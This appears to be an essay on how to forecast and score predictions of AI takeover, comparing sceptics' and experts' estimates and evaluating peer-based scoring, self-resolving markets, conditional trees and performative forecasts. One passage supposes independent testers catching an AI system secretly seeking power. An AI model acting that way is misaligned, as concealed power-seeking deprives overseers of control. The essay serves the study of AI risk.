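A takeover requires very capable AI, so forecasters who thought such AI was far off had a reason to give a takeover a low probability, such as 0.1%. That reason is weaker now that AI has progressed faster than they expected, and their error about AI progress can make their takeover forecasts seem untrustworthy.

How much new evidence should change a forecast depends on how the forecaster reached it. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will far surpass humans at everything by 2100, and a 5% chance that it would then take control. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. If recent progress convinces him that the 2% should be 80%, his estimate has to rise to 4%, or 40 times as much. But if he had started with a 90% chance of such AI and only a 0.11% chance that it would take control, his estimate would also be about 0.1%, and certainty that such AI will arrive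 would raise it only to 0.11%. Daniel would name the same price for a bet on AI taking control in both cases, so his bet would not show whether progress in AI should change his mind.

Real sceptics' low estimates seem to reflect a mixture of doubt that general AI will arrive soon and doubt that it would cause extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that general AI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. On this supposition, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, having earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.225%. The experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. So proof that general AI was coming would more than quadruple the superforecasters' figure but leave it below the experts' original 2%. In the 2023 project the two groups gave almost the same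 probability of powerful AI by 2100, which means that most of the difference between 0.12% and 20% came from what they expected to happen afterwards.

Speed still accounts for part of the difference. The sceptics' median date for AI becoming the main force in the world was 2450, and a sceptic who now thought it would be 2060 would have to bring forward some of the danger they had spread over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues list three other sources of disagreement besides how long it takes AI to far surpass humans:

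- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Test scores in mathematics bear only indirectly on how dangerous AI will be. Faster progress leaves governments less time to respond, and a more capable system has more ways to do harm. But predicting the Olympiad gold medal doesn't show that a forecaster has any special knowledge of what an AI would want. In Todd's comparison, company leaders judged the speed of AI best, but few people would take that as a reason to trust them on the danger of their own products.

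The complaint is stronger when it is about the sceptics' way of thinking. They assume that the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption has just failed badly on AI benchmarks. Ramsey judged a belief by the habit that produced it. By that test, if the same habit produced Daniel's takeover estimate, its failure on benchmarks is a reason to trust the estimate less.

But the habit also gave better forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture than the experts' optimism did. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So the people who underestimated how well AI would do on tests were right about how little it would change the economy in the same period. An AI takeover would be a change in the world rather than a test score, but it would come from systems far more capable than those of 2026, and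 nobody has a record of forecasting what such systems do.

Ruth needs an argument for the step from powerful AI to takeover, and Daniel needs one against it. Neither argument should depend on how well they forecast benchmarks. The sceptics among the 2023 participants said that seeing AI systems seek power or help to build lethal technology would change their minds. The worried group wanted evidence about whether researchers could reliably control what AI systems aim for.

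## Experiments with scores that do not wait for the event

Ruth has little reason to work harder on a forecast today for a reward that would arrive in 2101. Economists have therefore looked for ways to pay forecasters immediately, by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with the outcome. Several of these methods encourage honesty and effort, but it is much less clear whether the scores would differ if everyone shared the same mistake.

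### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, divides forecasters into groups that can't talk to each other. A forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median, so her best report is what she expects that median to be.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might still bring out her best estimate. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, they win, and none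 of them has a reason to change. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that they would reach her answer if they did it too. Then the only stable answer is 500 million, the result of careful work, which may differ from the number of people who will die.

The method also gives forecasters a reason to leave out information they think the other group doesn't have, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

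They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, such as the number of Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for $100 prizes for the smallest errors. Another competed for the same prizes, which went to the participants whose answers came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

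| Group | Participants | Error of central estimate | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the two scored groups were practically equal and both beat the control group. On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. People told to predict good forecasters' answers seem to have given their own instead. On the question of how many earthquakes there would be on 30 June, the superforecasters' median was 180. The group trying to match them said 133, almost the same as the 130 from the group trying to match reality.

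However, the superforecasters were competing for an accuracy prize, so anyone who predicted their forecasts was indirectly predicting the outcome. On a question about AI takeover by 2100, the other panel would have no outcome to be scored against either.

A second experiment came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would change the number of Covid deaths. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecasters also estimated total deaths without any sudden change of policy. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end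 of September.

So able forecasters who had been rewarded for predicting each other made the same large mistake. Ordinary scoring might not have prevented it, but would have penalised it once the deaths were known. Under reciprocal scoring, the prize depended only on predicting the other team's forecasts, and that team had access to the same epidemiological models and news. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The most common reason for not doing so was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

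Two panels of people who think eights are lucky would both give number 8 a 90% chance of selling before Easter, and everyone would get a perfect score.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that reciprocal scoring has worked in settings such as Covid policy. They argue that it depends on two assumptions, that forecasters get closer to the truth with more effort and that they have no easier way to predict each other. They doubt the first for AI extinction, where little evidence exists that could change anyone's mind. The second became doubtful when the 2022 medians were published. Someone who has to predict what superforecasters will say about extinction from AI by 2100 can start from their 2022 median of 0.38% and adjust it slightly without thinking about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this number a focal point. Later forecasts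 could cluster around it, and the narrower range would look like growing agreement.

### Answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a score for surveys on private matters such as opinions, where nobody can look up the right answer. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

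ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

Suppose 100 people say whether the chance of an AI takeover this century is above 5%. Forty say yes, and each predicts that half the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that a quarter of the group will say yes.

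| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 33% | +0.19 |
| No | 60% | 64% | −0.06 |

Before the results come in, each side expects its own answer to score higher, so each does best by answering honestly. Ruth says yes and thinks half of the group agrees with her. She knows that people who disagree will underestimate that share, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. She estimates that "yes" will score 0.35 and "no" −0.20. Daniel, who thinks only a quarter will say yes, expects "no" to score 0.10 and "yes" −0.17.

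The argument depends on the assumptions that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, that everyone starts with the same beliefs and revises them exactly as probability theory requires, and that the survey is too large for one answer to affect the shares. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, admitted that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions and tested whether the score works anyway. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People who could win money through the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than a control group did, and about as many real ones. This held even when they also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

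That is good evidence that the score encourages sincere answers. But people know whether they recognise a name, whereas Ruth can't find out the chance of a takeover by examining her own mind.

Prelec and others later adapted the idea to questions of fact. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* describes the rule, which is to choose the answer that more people gave than the group predicted. Suppose 60 of 100 people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% to agree. The other 40 know it isn't, and expect 70% to get it wrong. On average, the group predicts that 18% will say Sydney isn't the capital, but 40% do, so the rule chooses the right answer even though most people got it wrong.

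Picking the answer that is more common than people predicted can expose a common mistake, which reciprocal scoring can't do, but only if a minority knows better and knows that the mistake is common. If everyone is wrong and expects everyone else to agree, no answer is more common than predicted. On AI, the rule might also favour the sceptics for a reason other than knowledge. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's forecasts, so low answers could be more common than they predicted. That would show that they had misjudged their colleagues, but not that they had misjudged AI.

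### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's last forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report their own. After each report, the market closes with some small probability, such as 1 in 60, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants receive a flat fee. The payment to everyone else depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the last one. If *r* is the last forecast, *q* a participant's report and *q₀* the forecast just before it, the payment is

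r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose Ruth raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. If the market closes at 30%, she earns 0.3 × ln(2) + 0.7 × ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about 0.13. If it closes at 5%, she loses about 0.08.

Srinivasan and colleagues show why the last forecaster must not come too soon after the participant being scored. Suppose the market stands at 50%, and the first participant has weak evidence that lowers her own estimate to 49%. With different evidence she would have said 99%. If her score depends on the next person, who knows almost nothing and believes her, reporting 49% scores −0.693, while falsely reporting 99% scores −0.055. The lie scores higher because both then agree on a near-certainty. Its effect wears off if enough people with evidence of their own come in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each participant's best policy as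 long as the others are honest. Everyone could also repeat one number, but almost nobody would gain anything by it.

The proof assumes that participants are rational, don't mind risk, start with the same beliefs, and each hold some informative evidence. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the outcome. People who have all read the same tournament report don't meet the independence condition. Ruth and Daniel also don't start with the same beliefs, since they compare AI with different past events. If they started with the same beliefs, each could infer the other's evidence from an honest forecast, and their estimates would converge. Estimates in the 2022 tournament did not converge after four months of argument.

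If the assumptions held, a large enough market would get close to the truth, because the independent evidence would add up. But participants can agree on what their evidence means and all be wrong. Suppose the market stands at 0.1%, and ten people in turn each know a different piece of news about AI. Each piece is equally likely whether or not a takeover is coming, but all ten people think each piece is twice as likely if one is coming. Each person doubles the odds, and together they raise the forecast to about 51%. If later participants make the same assumption and have nothing to add, the market closes there and pays all ten as if they had improved the forecast.

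Srinivasan and colleagues left empirical tests to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) mentions an earlier market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market at its final prices. Traders had expected the replication results to determine the payouts, so this is not evidence for self-settling markets. The survey describes an ordinary market that settles on its own price as a bubble, in which nothing outside the market gives the price a value.

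*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) questions the assumption that everyone takes part exactly once, and warns that such a market would be tricky to run if anyone could join. *Evidence Markets* (2026) presents a design in which traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts, and notes that the usual guarantees of honesty weaken when the same people trade and check each other's evidence. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes using peer scoring and early indicators in a worldwide system for forecasts up to 2050. The system would label those scores as provisional and keep them separate from checks against facts, which seems the right way to report them.

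### Breaking a remote event into steps

Forecasters can instead look for earlier events that bear on the remote one. The Forecasting Research Institute arranges questions about such events in conditional trees, where each possible answer leads to a new estimate of the final event. Suppose the question is whether, by 2030, independent testers will catch an AI system secretly seeking power. Ruth gives this a 50% chance, and would put a takeover at 35% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no". Daniel gives it 10%, and would put a takeover at 0.55% after a "yes" and 0.05% after a "no". Weighted by the chance of each answer, the takeover estimates still average 20% for Ruth and 0.1% for Daniel.

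A "yes" in 2030 would favour Ruth by 5 to 1, and a "no" would favour Daniel by 1.8 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than a century without a takeover, which favours Daniel by only 1.25 to 1. If both had given "yes" a 10% chance and it happened, they would also discover a shared mistake that they could not have found from any of the peer-based scores.

But the result would settle only the forecast about the testers. After a "yes", Ruth would say 35% and Daniel 0.55%, and no question settled in 2030 would show which was right. Adding steps would settle more questions, but the last step, from the latest settled event to a takeover, would always remain unsettled. If both were wrong to think that such behaviour in tests makes a takeover more likely, the tree would not reveal it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring to find forecasters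 who can judge which early questions are most informative. This would help to choose questions, but reciprocal scoring again measures those judgments against other people's opinions.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of Covid if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mask rule, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

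The same could happen with a treaty on AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous. If it does, the chance of a takeover is 30% without a treaty and 15% with one, and governments sign one 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the chance is 2% without a treaty and 1% with one, and governments sign one 5% of the time. The treaty halves the risk in both cases, but the chance of a takeover is 12.2% if governments sign and 3.4% if they don't, because they mostly sign when the danger is greatest. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. In this example, an immediate treaty would cut the risk from 7.6% to 3.8%.

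### Warnings that prevent the event

A forecast of an AI takeover may change the chance of one. If governments believe Ruth's 20% and prevent a takeover by imposing strict controls, her score will be worse than Daniel's. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that affect what they predict.

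Their main example is an epidemic. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Then no forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it. If people respond gradually, there can be a correct forecast. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 24% without any warning, and publishing a forecast lowers that chance by half the published figure. Then a forecast of 16% is correct, since 24% − 8% = 16%.

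A conditional forecast may work when no single number does. In the epidemic example, the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Officials then order distancing, and the forecast is still correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when, once we know the condition, the forecast provides no further information about the outcome. This holds, for example, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

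Ruth could say "20% without new controls on AI and 3% with them". But her warning might also make engineers more careful or one company hurry to beat another, whether or not governments act. And visible danger might cause both the controls and the takeover, as in the treaty example. Her forecast would meet the condition only if it listed all of these influences.

Even then, ordinary proper scores can reward a false forecast. Suppose a large outbreak has a 30% chance with distancing and a 95% chance without it, and officials choose whichever course has the lower forecast. Only the forecast for the chosen course can be scored. If the forecaster is honest, officials choose distancing, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she falsely says that an outbreak is certain with distancing, they choose not to distance. Her 95% forecast is then scored, and her expected penalty falls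 to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, even though her false forecast has made an outbreak more likely.

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One combines a proper score with the interests of whoever acts on the forecast. If the forecaster also loses a full point whenever an outbreak happens, she expects to lose 0.51 if she is honest and almost exactly 1 if she lies. This fixes her incentive, though after a takeover the penalty would still have to reach her. The other remedy scores her on an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it. That estimate requires at least two yes-or-no outcomes produced under the same conditions, and there will be only one for the century.

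Conditional forecasts also can't be checked if their condition is never met. If everyone agrees that a takeover has a 20% chance without controls, and governments impose controls, nobody will see what would have happened without them. A century without a takeover would fit both a sound warning that governments heeded in time and a shared mistake that led them to impose unnecessary controls.
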